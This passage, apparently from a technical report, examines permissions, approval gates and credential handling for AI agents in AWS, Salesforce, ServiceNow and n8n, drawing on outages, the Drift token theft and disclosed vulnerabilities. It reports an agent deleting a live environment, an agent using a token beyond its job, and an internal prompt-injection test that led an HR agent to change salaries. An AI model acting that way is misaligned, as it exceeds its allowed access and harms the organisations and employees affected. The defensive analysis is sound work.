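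Two of the outages account for most of the published figures. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times, and Amazon's marketplaces recorded about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, names Amazon Q as one of the causes. On 5 March, orders in North America fell by 99%, a loss of about 6.3 million. According to the documents, the cause was a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process.

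Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones whose failure directly affects customers. The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* lists the main requirements:

- two people review each change before it goes into production
- engineers record and approve every production change in an internal system called Modeled Change Management
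- engineers use an automated coding system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules
- directors and vice presidents audit how their teams write, approve and deploy code

Treadwell described these measures as temporary "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards, some using fixed rules and some using agents. Two-person approval was not a new idea at Amazon, and Business Insider's report, as excerpted in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, traced some of the failures to such basic mechanisms being "either lacking or bypassed". The report also mentioned changes that spread too widely because the systems distributing them lacked suitable safeguards.

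Amazon issued another correction on 11 March, saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company conceded that its systems had let the mistake do more damage than they should have. AWS was not involved. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

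This denial is compatible with the reset because the reported rules cover every change to a critical system, whether a person or a model wrote it. Amazon could therefore tighten approval for AI-assisted changes without a rule specifically about them. A rule covering all changes is also easier to enforce, since a deployment system can count approvals but can't reliably detect whether an engineer took an idea from a chatbot.

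### The evidence for AI as the cause

The case against Kiro in the Cost Explorer outage depends on anonymous employees, and Amazon has answered only part of their account. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it. Without that report, outsiders can't check what the engineer asked Kiro to do, which permissions the role contained or why recovery reportedly took so long. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date, 15 December.

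If the employees' account is accurate, the agent and the permissions were both causes. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, but an engineer working by hand with the same broad role might never have considered deleting a live environment to fix a problem in it. Amazon argued that a person could have made the same mistake. That makes the role dangerous, but a person might still have been less likely to make the mistake. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, it would have to compare failure rates for similar changes made with and without the tools, and it has published no such figures.

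The evidence from March suggests that AI played a smaller role than early headlines indicated. Amazon lost 120,000 orders in the outage that the documents linked to Amazon Q, and more than fifty times as many in the one they attributed to a skipped approval process. The first is probably the incident that Amazon traced to the outdated wiki. If so, an engineer rather than an agent made the change, acting on bad advice, and a permissions boundary on the AI tool would not have stopped it. AWS would still have the same weakness if engineers kept their broad roles, because an engineer could read a blocked agent's recommendation and carry out the deletion personally.

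The deleted reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" is harder to interpret, because it might have been an embarrassing finding or an early guess that the meeting's organisers could not support. Treadwell acknowledged, in a note that CNBC obtained, that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. AI may also have contributed indirectly, since NDTV reports that it let engineers ship more code, which caused problems in the usual review process. Neither the note nor the article includes the number of outages that resulted.

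### What a second reviewer could have caught

The deletion that the employees described would have been easy to question if a reviewer had seen it in advance. Deleting a live environment is a conspicuous step, and a colleague could have asked why the fix required it and how long rebuilding would take. But engineers often review code changes, and an agent working directly on a live system can delete something without producing any code to review. AWS would have needed to hold the deletion request until the colleague answered.

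The wiki error would have been much harder to catch. The engineer's change presumably looked reasonable to someone who believed the wiki's advice, and a reviewer who consulted the same wiki would have found support for it. Probably only a reviewer who knew the system independently of the wiki, or a test that compared the displayed delivery times with correct ones, would have exposed the mistake. Adding more reviewers with the same information would not have helped much, just as requiring three people's approval did not stop Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders.

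The change on 5 March bypassed the formal approval process, so that process could not have caught any errors. A stricter review rule doesn't solve this problem if engineers can still deploy without following it. The deployment system has to reject any change that lacks two recorded approvals, even if the engineer's role would otherwise allow it. Amazon would still need a way to make urgent repairs when no second reviewer is available, and an agent should not be able to use that emergency route merely because its operator can.

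## Business records in Salesforce and ServiceNow

An AWS role can stop an agent from deleting a server, but business records need limits on individual fields. Support staff may change one field in a customer record every day, while only the finance department should change another. Companies keep such records in a customer relationship management system (CRM), a shared database of customers, sales and support requests. Salesforce sells one of the most widely used CRMs, and ServiceNow sells a platform for requests inside a company, such as IT faults and questions for the personnel department. Both companies now offer agents that can change records in these systems.

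### Objects, records and fields

Salesforce limits a user's writes at three levels. Object permissions determine whether the user can create, read, edit or delete a type of record, such as a case (a customer's request for support) or an account (the customer itself). Sharing settings determine which individual records of that type the user can access. Field permissions determine which values in a record the user can see or edit.

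An agent that handles delivery complaints should be able to change a case's status but not a customer's credit limit.

| Attempted write | Object | Record | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a delivery case | Can edit cases | Shared with the agent | Can edit status | Allowed |
| Close a legal dispute | Can edit cases | Not shared | Can edit status | Refused |
| Correct a phone number | Can edit accounts | Shared with the agent | Can edit phone | Allowed |
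| Raise a credit limit | Can edit accounts | Shared with the agent | Can only read credit limit | Refused |

The agent needs to edit accounts because customers change their phone numbers, so only the field permission protects the credit limit.

These permissions do not restrict the value entered in a field. An agent that may edit a case's status can close a complaint that nobody has dealt with, unless the procedure that makes the change checks that someone has. In Salesforce, that procedure is usually either a flow, which an administrator builds on screen, or code written in Apex, Salesforce's own programming language. A badly configured flow can also bypass the permissions. If a developer sets a flow for credit limits to run in "system context", it ignores the user's permissions, and the agent could use it to raise the limit even if its own permissions forbid this.

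### Identity and actions in Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents. An employee agent works for someone logged in to the company's Salesforce system, while a service agent answers the company's customers through channels such as email and messaging. According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, an employee agent runs each action under the identity of the person who typed the prompt. A manager and a junior colleague using the same agent can therefore see different data. A service agent runs actions under its own identity. Its developer must assign it a Salesforce user account, and that account's permissions apply to every customer's request.

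The developer also decides which actions the agent can take. Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks* describes an agent as a set of subagents, each with its own job, instructions and actions. An action points to a flow, Apex code or a prompt template. The developer must define each action for the subagent and then list it among the tools the model may choose. Access can also depend on a condition. In one Salesforce example, the agent cannot pass a customer to the subagent for orders and refunds until it has verified the customer's identity.

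Unlike the PocketOS agent, which wrote its own request to Railway's API, an Agentforce agent normally chooses from a list of actions and fills in their inputs. A developer can therefore restrict a write much more tightly than permissions alone would. In a guide to employee agents, Salesforce describes a fictional medical device maker whose agent creates sales opportunities, which are records of possible deals. The model supplies the project name, closing date and description. The flow behind the action always sets the stage to "Qualification", so the action cannot create a deal that is already marked as won, even if the employee's permissions would allow it.

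The inputs are harder to control in a service agent. Its account may have access to every customer's orders, which exposes it to the same confused-deputy problem as the refund workflow. Salesforce prohibits custom actions that let users directly supply generic record references, object names or field names. An action that returns private data or changes records must also use a verified customer identity. Salesforce illustrates this with an order lookup:

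1. The customer proves their identity, normally with a one-time password that the agent sends to their email address.
2. Agentforce stores the customer's ID in a variable that the customer cannot set by typing in the chat.
3. The action takes the ID from that variable and the order number from the customer.
4. The flow retrieves the orders that belong to that ID and looks for the number among them.

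If the number belongs to somebody else, the flow finds nothing, even if the model has treated the customer's claim as true. Salesforce wrote these rules for developers who distribute packaged actions to other companies. A company that builds an action for its own use has to apply the same rules itself.

### Confirmation by the person in the chat

Salesforce tells these developers to always have the agent ask for confirmation before it changes a company's data or sends an email on the user's behalf. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* lists this control as an optional true-or-false setting on each action. Salesforce's sample code turns it on for the "Get Experience Details" action, which appears only to look something up. Asking users to confirm lookups adds to approval fatigue without preventing any bad writes.

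In *Exercise 3* of Salesforce's official workshop, participants build an agent that can escalate, comment on or close a support case, and they require confirmation for all three actions. The agent restates the case and the intended change, then waits for approval. The workshop materials warn that confirmation does not stop the agent from doing the wrong thing, such as escalating the same case twice. Participants therefore add a variable, CaseIsEscalated, which starts as false and becomes true after an escalation. The agent's instructions tell it not to escalate again if the variable is true.

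This works for one case in one conversation. The variable starts as false even if a colleague escalated the case yesterday. Nothing in the exercise resets it if the user escalates one case and then asks about another, so the agent may refuse a legitimate request. A check inside the flow would be more reliable because it could read the case's current state from the database immediately before the write.

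The value of confirmation also depends on who gives it. With an employee agent, as with Kiro, the person whose permissions the agent is using confirms the action. With a service agent, the customer does, and a customer who has asked for a higher credit limit will confirm the increase. For separation of duties, the action would have to create a request for someone in the finance department to approve.

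### What Agentforce logs

An administrator can switch on two kinds of tracing in Salesforce. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Monitoring* describes session tracing, which covers the conversation, as a step-by-step record of inputs, decisions, actions and outputs. Platform tracing records the work behind the conversation, including each model call, flow and piece of Apex code, with its duration and any error. Both use the same trace identifier, so an investigator can connect a customer's message to the database operation that followed it.

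*Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026) gives an example of why the conversation alone is not enough. An action called "Get Account" failed although the flow behind it had finished without an error. One step in the trace was named "createrecord", which suggests that the agent had added a customer, but the step's details showed that it was a query that had affected no rows. The flow had searched for an account and found none.

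Salesforce starts platform tracing only when an administrator turns it on, and it does not fill in earlier activity. Session tracing also has to be turned on, as do enhanced event logs, which record the conversation for debugging. A company that discovers these settings during an investigation will therefore have no trace of the incident. Even with tracing on, a count of affected rows shows only that something changed, so a company that needs to restore a credit limit also needs a record of the previous value.

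### The stolen Drift tokens

In August 2025, intruders copied data from many companies' Salesforce systems without logging in as a user. They used OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's chat program for turning website visitors into sales leads. The companies had each connected Drift to Salesforce.

An OAuth access token often expires within hours. The server can also issue a refresh token, which Drift exchanges for a new access token whenever it needs one, so that nobody at each company has to reconnect it. Depending on the settings, a refresh token may work for months or until someone revokes it. A thief who has the refresh token, and any secret that identifies Drift to the server, can make the same exchange without a password or second factor, because the server treats the exchange as part of a connection that a person already approved.

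Companies often connect such products through an integration account, a CRM user created for software rather than for a person. Because the account serves the whole sales team, it usually has wider access than any one salesperson. Nobody uses it day to day, so an unfamiliar entry in its recent activity is likely to go unnoticed.

The intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens for Drift's connections, according to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They were using tokens to copy Salesforce data by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists cases, accounts, users and opportunities among the copied records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more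 than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The intruders searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data storage company Snowflake. Support cases can contain these because customers sometimes paste credentials into them when asking for help. The intruders also deleted the query jobs they had run, but this did not affect the logs, according to Malpedia, a reference site on malicious software. Companies could still check the logs for evidence of what had been taken.

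On 20 August, Salesloft announced a "security issue" in Drift and asked customers to reconnect it to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. The announcement did not mention that the tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google's researchers published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) on 26 August. On 28 August, they widened its warning to cover every token stored in or connected to Drift. The intruders had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesforce blocked Drift from its platform the same day.

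Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce itself. The requests carried valid tokens, so Salesforce answered them. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack calls the wider problem "authorization sprawl". Attackers who stay within the access a company has already granted often go undetected because they don't need to break any security controls.

The known harm was data theft, but the same arrangement can also expose a company to unauthorised writes. Drift needed at least some write access to add leads to the CRM. If a customer's token also allowed Drift to edit accounts, a thief could have used equally valid requests to change contact details or raise credit limits. Salesforce would have attributed those changes to the Drift connection, along with Drift's legitimate ones. After ten days of false edits, the company would have had to work out which entries to trust, whereas theft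 alone leaves its own copy of the data correct.

The CRM has to enforce the limits. The intruders did not go through the chat program, so a confirmation prompt there would not have helped. A token that could create leads but not read cases would have been of little use to them, and one that could not edit accounts would also have prevented the hypothetical changes. Salesloft was an attractive target because it held tokens for many companies, and workflow tools that store credentials for many systems are attractive for the same reason.

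### Identities and role masks in ServiceNow

ServiceNow separates permission to start an agent from permission to do things through it. An access control list (ACL) specifies who may start the agent. The designer chooses the identity it runs under, and ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes two options. An "AI user" is a fixed account with its own roles. With a "dynamic user", the agent runs as whoever invoked it.

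For a dynamic user, the designer can add a role mask, a list of the roles that the agent may borrow from that person. It works like the permissions boundary in AWS, except that ServiceNow can apply it at several layers. A workflow may call an agent, which may call a tool, and some tools (those that ServiceNow calls skills) can have masks of their own. If the person has the set of roles U, and the workflow, agent and skill have the masks W, A and S, the skill runs with

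U ∩ W ∩ A ∩ S,

the roles that appear in all four sets. ServiceNow also checks the ACL at each layer against the roles that remain at that point.

A personnel manager might have the roles "employee", "leave approver" and "payroll editor". The workflow's mask allows "employee" and "leave approver", and the agent's mask allows "employee" and "payroll editor". The agent therefore runs with only the "employee" role. It cannot edit the payroll, even though the manager can and the agent's mask would permit it, because the workflow's mask has already removed the "payroll editor" role.

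When a designer sets a workflow or agent to run as an AI user, ServiceNow applies all of that account's roles, without a mask. If a workflow runs as an AI user, the ACLs on the agents it calls also check the AI user's roles, so only the workflow's own ACL checks the employee's roles. Even a workflow masked to a few roles can call an agent that runs as an AI user with more roles, provided the workflow's remaining roles satisfy that agent's ACL.

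There are good reasons to allow this. For example, an employee who requests a laptop shouldn't need permission to edit the stock list, but the workflow has to edit it to reserve one. However, an administrator may see the narrow mask on the workflow and wrongly assume that it limits everything the workflow calls.

### Supervised and autonomous tools

The designer also sets each tool to run in supervised mode, where a person oversees its action, or in autonomous mode, where it runs without waiting for anyone. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends supervision for agents that can perform sensitive or critical actions. Because each tool has its own setting, an HR agent could look up a holiday balance without interruption but stop before changing a bank account.

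Supervision does not change the agent's identity, so a supervised tool that runs under a powerful AI user still has all of that user's roles when somebody approves the action. The approver may also be the person who made the request. The MIT-hosted AI Agent Index describes the agents that customers build on the platform as seeking "user approval to continue". The confirmation prompts in Agentforce and Kiro have the same limitation. Approval by the requester is suitable when an employee wants to check a ticket before the agent submits it, but not when the employee is asking for a pay rise, which someone else should approve.

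### The flaw disclosed in January 2026

Running an agent as the user only works if the platform has identified the right user. On 12 January 2026, ServiceNow disclosed a flaw that let someone without a login impersonate a user and do whatever that user could do. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had reported it on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later.

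The flaw lay in the connection between ServiceNow's older chatbot interface and its newer agents. The chatbot could only run procedures that a developer had defined in advance, so an intruder impersonating a user there could do limited harm. But one of the agents ServiceNow supplied could create records in any table (Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*). User accounts and their roles are also records, so an intruder impersonating an administrator could have used the agent to gain lasting control of a company's system.

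ServiceNow replaced the affected connection's credentials and removed the agent. It updated the systems it hosts and gave updates to customers who host their own. The company told customers it knew of no attacks on them through the flaw.

Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for this kind of software, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The core failure was an ordinary flaw in identity checking, which would have been serious even without agents. The agent made it worse because it could perform general-purpose writes. A role mask that excluded administrator roles would have reduced the damage, as would limiting the agent to creating one type of record. Salesforce's ban on user-supplied object names addresses the same danger.

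Removing one agent does not prevent a customer from building another with the same access. Costello recommends that companies require a second authentication factor before linking an outside chat identity to a ServiceNow user, and that they approve new agents before use. He also advises switching off agents unused for 90 days. In this case, an active agent could run even if nobody had deployed it to a chat channel, so an unused agent was not necessarily harmless.

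### The HR agent that changed salaries

Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, described another failure in an interview with Analytics India Magazine. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports that ServiceNow's security team used prompt injection in an internal test in 2025 to make an agent change employees' salaries. The agent's job was to handle routine HR requests, and nothing outside the model stopped the change.

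According to the article's fuller explanation, the agent could call a function that wrote to the compensation database, although it was not supposed to use it. This is more plausible than Cross's summary, which suggests that an agent with only read access to salaries can be prompted to change them, because a prompt cannot give write access to an account that lacks it.

The article does not specify which identity the agent ran under. If it had run as an ordinary employee, the database should have blocked the change, because ordinary employees cannot set salaries. The agent therefore probably used an account with wider access, unless the testers were logged in as people who could edit pay. If they were, running the agent as the user would not have blocked the change, and a role mask without payroll roles would have been better protection.

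An agent that answers questions about holidays needs neither access to salaries nor the function that changes them, so a developer could remove both without affecting its work. Casey favours human approval before high-stakes actions, which would include pay changes prepared by an agent. The approver would have to be someone in payroll, because supervised mode would achieve nothing if the person who persuaded the agent to make the change could also approve it.

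### Acting as the user or as a service account

A service account belongs to software rather than a person. Examples are Drift's integration accounts, a ServiceNow AI user and the account behind an Agentforce service agent. Whether an agent uses a service account or the user's own identity affects what it can do and what an investigator can find out afterwards.

| | Acting as the user | Acting as a service account |
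|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Whatever that person may do, less any mask | The same actions for everyone who can start the agent |
| Running overnight | Needs a stored token for an absent person | Needs no particular person |
| What a basic log shows | The person's name | The software's name |
| What that log can hide | That a model chose the action | Who asked for it |
| Typical failure | The agent inherits a powerful user's access | The agent does something the requester could not |

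When the agent acts as the user, a support clerk cannot use it to raise a credit limit, just as delegated authority limited the refund clerk's assistant. But if a finance manager asks the same agent to tidy up a customer's account, the agent can change the limit, perhaps without the manager intending it. A mask or a shorter list of actions has to remove the access this job does not need.

A service account gives more predictable results. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, says that everyone who runs an agent with service credentials gets the same permissions. An administrator can test the agent once and know that its access will not change with the next user. But the company using the agent must then check separately whether each requester is entitled to the result, as Salesforce does with its verified customer ID. Without that check, anyone allowed to start the agent can use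 all of its permissions.

When an employee leaves the company, closing their account should end an agent's ability to act as them. A service account continues to work, so overnight jobs keep running, but an old connection can also keep its access long after people have forgotten why it exists.

Logs therefore need both names, as in Microsoft's list of what to record. Glean records the user or schedule that started a run alongside the agent's action. It also keeps the credential out of the model's context, so the agent never holds a token it could use for something else, as the agent at PocketOS did.

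## Approval steps and stored credentials in n8n

If a model never holds a credential, as in Glean's design, the platform around it has to store the credential and control which workflows may use it. n8n is an orchestration platform that companies run on their own servers or rent as a cloud service.

A workflow in n8n starts with a trigger, such as a submitted form, a schedule or a message from another program. The steps after it, known as nodes, process data or use credentials stored in n8n to call other systems. One type of node is an AI agent, and the developer connects other nodes to it as tools. As in Agentforce, the developer can fix some of a tool's inputs and let the model fill in the rest.

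### Roles, projects and editions

n8n groups workflows and credentials into projects. Every user has a personal project, and n8n's *Organize work in projects* describes team projects in which several people can work. n8n's *See available roles* lists three roles within a project. Viewers can only read. Editors can create, change, run and delete workflows and credentials, and admins can also manage the members. Many of these features depend on the edition:

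| Feature | n8n's cloud service | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of an agent's tool calls | No restriction listed | No restriction listed |
| Sharing workflows and credentials | All plans | Business, Enterprise |
| Team projects | Starter (1), Pro (3), Enterprise (unlimited) | Business (6), Enterprise (unlimited) |
| Project Editor role | Pro | Enterprise |
| Project Viewer role | Enterprise | Enterprise |
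| Custom roles, external secrets store, log export | Enterprise | Enterprise |

A company can add an approval step cheaply, but has to pay more to control who can change it. The cloud Starter and self-hosted Business plans include team projects but not the editor or viewer roles, so everyone in a project seems to be an admin. On the self-hosted Community edition, users can't share workflows. A small team might share one login instead, and its logs would then show the same name for everyone.

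### The stages of an approval gate

n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* explains how a developer can make an agent wait for a person before it runs a particular tool. For the $480 dishwasher refund, the gate would work like this:

1. The agent chooses the refund tool and fills in the order number and amount. Because the tool requires review, n8n does not run it.
2. The platform saves the workflow's state, meaning the data so far, the proposed call and the point at which to continue. A server restart should then not lose the request.
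3. n8n sends the request to a reviewer through one of nine channels, including Slack, Microsoft Teams and email.
4. The workflow waits.
5. The reviewer approves or denies the call.
6. After an approval, n8n runs the tool with the inputs that the model chose. After a denial, it cancels the call and informs the model.
7. If nobody answers, the workflow should time out without paying. n8n's guide covers only the two answers, so the developer has to plan for silence.

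n8n can send the approval request to someone outside the conversation. A customer might ask the agent for a refund in a chat on the shop's website, while a supervisor receives the request in Slack. This allows separation of duties, which the default prompts in Agentforce and Kiro don't provide. n8n doesn't require it, though, so a developer can also send the approval request back to the customer.

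The developer writes the message that the reviewer sees. n8n supplies the tool's name, which is its node's name, and the inputs that the model filled in. A reviewer would learn very little from a node name like "HTTP Request 3". The message may also omit values that the developer set in advance, such as the account a refund comes from, unless the developer adds them.

n8n enforces a denial, but the agent's next step depends on the model. n8n tells developers to explain the review in the agent's system prompt so that it responds sensibly, perhaps by telling the user or suggesting an alternative. An agent that still wants to pay might try another tool, such as one that can send any request to the payment provider. Every tool capable of making the payment therefore needs the gate.

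An auditor would want to know who approved the refund. n8n's *Stream logs to external systems* lists the events that a company can export. They include "Workflow waiting", "Workflow resumed" and "Tool called", but the list has no event for an approval or denial. The workflow should therefore write the reviewer's name, the decision and the exact request to a separate log. Exporting events matters because n8n first writes them to a file on its own server, where an intruder might alter them.

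### The callback task in AWS Step Functions

Step Functions is Amazon's service for running workflows on AWS. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes a callback task, which pauses a workflow until another program returns a task token. The token is a random string that identifies the paused task. The workflow sends it with the request, and the other program returns it by calling SendTaskSuccess or SendTaskFailure.

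AWS handles the pause, but the developer has to build the message and the page with the approve button. n8n provides both, so its gate takes less work. AWS is more explicit about how long a task can wait. A callback task can wait until the workflow reaches its one-year limit, although an approval could become stale in that time. The developer can set a shorter limit, called a heartbeat timeout. If it is 600 seconds and no valid token arrives in that time, the task fails with a timeout error.

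AWS creates a new token after a timeout. If the workflow then asks for approval again, a supervisor who clicks the button in the old message should not release the new request. The token identifies the task but not the approver, so the approval page has to check who the supervisor is and whether they also requested the refund. AWS also passes the workflow any data the page sends back with the token. The payment step should take the amount from the saved request rather than from this data, because an error in the page could change what the supervisor approved.

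### A refund whose confirmation is lost

A lost confirmation can double the refund even after a supervisor has approved it, because the workflow cannot distinguish a lost response from a request that never arrived. The identifier that stays the same for every attempt, so that a repeated request takes effect once, is called an idempotency key. Here the workflow uses the key "refund-7316", the number of the approved refund request:

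| Event | Without a key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Provider pays $480 | Provider records the key, pays $480 and saves the result |
| Lost response | Workflow sees a timeout | Workflow sees a timeout |
| Retry | Provider pays another $480 | Provider finds the key and returns the saved result |
| Total paid | $960 | $480 |

The provider needs a rule for each situation in which it might receive a key:

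- If the key is new, it records the key and processes the request.
- If it has finished a request with that key, it returns the saved result.
- If it is still processing that request, it tells the caller to wait.
- If the key is familiar but the amount or recipient has changed, it refuses.

It must check for the key and record it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, it could treat the key as unused both times and pay twice.

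The workflow has to create the idempotency key before the first attempt and save it with the approval. If the payment step generates the key, each retry may get a new one and refund the customer again. A key based on the workflow run also changes if someone restarts the failed refund as a new run. The order number is too broad to use as the key, because the shop may owe the customer a second refund on the same order.

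The choice of idempotency key matters more when an agent issues refunds, because the agent may call the refund tool again after a timeout. The approval step will then send the supervisor a second request that looks like the first, and a supervisor who assumes that the first payment failed will probably approve it. If ordinary workflow code takes the key from the refund request, the provider still pays only once. If the model fills in the key, it may generate a new one, and the provider could pay twice.

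Some providers also refuse to refund more than the customer originally paid. That limit would block the second $480 refund, even if an agent split it into two payments of $240, but it would not stop a $50 goodwill refund from going out twice. Providers may delete old idempotency keys, so before retrying a week-old failure, the workflow should check with the provider whether the refund has already been paid.

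### What an editor gains from a shared workflow

A finance manager might build a workflow in which a form collects the order number, a second node calculates the refund, and a third pays it using the manager's credential for the payment provider. The manager then shares the workflow, but not the credential, with a clerk.

According to n8n's *Share with others*, a clerk who is given access to a refund workflow can run it with every credential in it, even those not shared with the clerk. The clerk cannot edit the payment node, because it uses an unshared credential, but can edit the calculation before it. If the payment node takes its amount from that calculation, the clerk can double every refund without editing the node or seeing the credential. n8n describes these restrictions as least privilege. They protect the credential and the node's settings but not the data that reaches the node,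 so the workflow can become the clerk's confused deputy.

Sharing the credential directly gives the clerk more freedom. According to n8n's *Share credentials securely*, recipients can't see or edit a credential's details but can run and publish workflows with it. The clerk could therefore build a refund workflow without an approval step, because that step exists only in the manager's workflow and the payment provider accepts any valid request that carries the credential.

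The rule for personal credentials is stricter in team projects, where only the owner and people with whom the owner has directly shared the credential can run or publish a workflow that uses it. This rule doesn't protect credentials that belong to the project from its editors. They can change any workflow in the project, so they could disconnect the refund tool from its review step.

In the forum thread *Security risk using credentials from other users in the same n8n instance?*, the administrator of a cloud instance reported being able to select other users' private credentials when adding a node. An administrator could do this by accident, because n8n might select another person's email account by default. n8n now says that a credential's owner must share it before instance owners and administrators can use it in a team project. This rule doesn't appear to cover an administrator's personal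 space, and administrators can still view and share every credential on the instance.

n8n is also testing a feature that addresses the clerk's borrowed authority more directly. With n8n's *End-user credentials*, each person connects their own account, and the workflow uses the account of whoever triggers it, so the clerk's own refund limit applies. But the feature requires an Enterprise plan and works only with OAuth, and n8n advises against relying on it in production while it is in preview. It also needs a user to trigger the workflow, so it doesn't suit scheduled jobs.

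### One server with many credentials

n8n encrypts the credentials in its database, which helps if a thief copies only the database. The running server has to decrypt them to do its work, however, so an intruder who controls it can probably obtain or use them all. Such an intruder could contact the payment provider directly, as the thieves with Drift's tokens contacted Salesforce, and no approval step in n8n would apply. Projects do not contain the damage either, because all projects on an instance share one deployment and one database.

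A simple calculation shows how sharing a server joins risks that would otherwise be separate. Suppose a company has 20 workflows with one credential each, and each workflow independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder take over its server. With 20 servers, the expected number of exposed credentials is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. With one server, a weakness in any workflow exposes all 20 credentials, so the expected number is

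20 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 3.6,

or about 18 times as many. The percentages are invented, and real failures are not independent, since a flaw in n8n itself can affect many servers at once.

n8n disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2026-21858, in January 2026. Certain workflows with public forms could give someone without a login access to files on the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0. Cyera, which found the flaw, called n8n "a single point of failure" because it keeps so many credentials in one place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity "Ni8mare" Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers*.

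Cyera reported the flaw on 9 November 2025, and n8n released the fix, version 1.121.0, on 18 November. n8n announced the flaw 50 days later, on 7 January. n8n (2026) says it waited to give customers time to update and to reduce the risk of widespread attacks. But until then, people who ran their own servers didn't know why this update was urgent, and many had not installed it.

Estimates of the exposure differ widely:

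| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cyera | About 100,000 servers |
| Shadowserver, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems | More than 105,000 of over 230,000 instances, later about 59,500 |
| Censys, which also scans the internet | 26,512 hosts |
| Horizon3.ai, a security testing company | None of its customers' instances |

Cybersecurity Dive reported Shadowserver's figures. Censys counted hosts running a version older than the fix, whether or not they had a workflow an intruder could use, so the scans probably overstate how many servers were open to attack. King (2026), writing for Horizon3.ai in *The Ni8mare Test*, argues that few real installations met the necessary conditions. That result may be too low, because the company's customers pay for security testing and may be more careful than most.

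Early reports found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. In March 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a different n8n flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, as SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports. VulnCheck, a security company, then counted more than 14,000 n8n instances that were still vulnerable.

Attackers were also exploiting critical flaws in two similar platforms, Orkes Conductor by September 2026 and Node-RED by November, according to Arghire's *Critical Orkes Conductor Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (2026) and *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* (2026).

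### The remedies and their costs

**Separate instances.** A company can run its payment workflows on one server and its public forms on another, so that an intruder who takes over the form server finds no payment credential. The company then has to maintain two installations, and the slow response to the January flaw suggests that many companies struggle to keep even one updated. The form server also needs a way to request refunds, and if the payment server accepts every request without checking it, the separation adds little protection.

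**Per-workflow credentials.** If each workflow has its own narrow credential, an intruder may still steal them all, but each permits less. The company can also revoke one without stopping the other workflows. This doesn't require an expensive n8n plan, but forty workflows that each use three systems would need 120 credentials, which somebody has to create, renew and eventually delete. Each system a workflow connects to must also offer narrow permissions, which Railway's API tokens did not.

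A small, separate project can hold the payment credential and the sub-workflow that uses it, which also contains the approval step and the idempotency key. If the sub-workflow's settings allow it, workflows in other projects can call it without getting the credential. People editing those workflows could request a refund but could not remove the approval step. This arrangement uses a team project, and the cloud Starter plan includes only one.

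n8n can fetch secrets from an **external secrets store**, such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager, when it needs them. The company can then change a secret in one place and give its test and production servers different ones. This requires an Enterprise plan as well as the store itself. n8n warns that workflows using a vault's secrets fail at startup until the first fetch finishes, so a slow vault can hold up payments.

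An external secret store offers less protection against a compromised server, which can still fetch any secret its identity has permission to read. According to n8n's *Use external secret stores*, an administrator can restrict a vault to one project, but new vaults are available across the whole instance by default. AWS vaults that rely on n8n detecting its AWS identity automatically all share one set of permissions. Giving them different permissions requires a separate AWS user and access key for each vault.

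**Review of workflow changes.** A second person reviewing changes could notice that the clerk had doubled the refund calculation or that an editor had disconnected the approval step. Workato, a competing platform, has a setting that requires approval before deployment. Its *Review and approve deployments* explains that project roles determine who can review, approve and deploy. The approval requirement also has to apply to the credential, because otherwise an editor can use the credential in another workflow that nobody reviews.

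The main drawback of reviewing every change is the time it takes. In the forum thread *How do you review n8n Enterprise workflows without a full staging environment?*, a company with about 90 people building workflows every day asks how to review each change before it reaches production. If each person made one change a day and each review took five minutes, reviewing would take seven and a half hours a day. The company also can't build a realistic test environment, because many of the outside services it uses don't offer test accounts. It would be more practical to review only the workflows that can move money, delete data or change permissions, along with any sub-workflows they call.

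## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment and three-person approval

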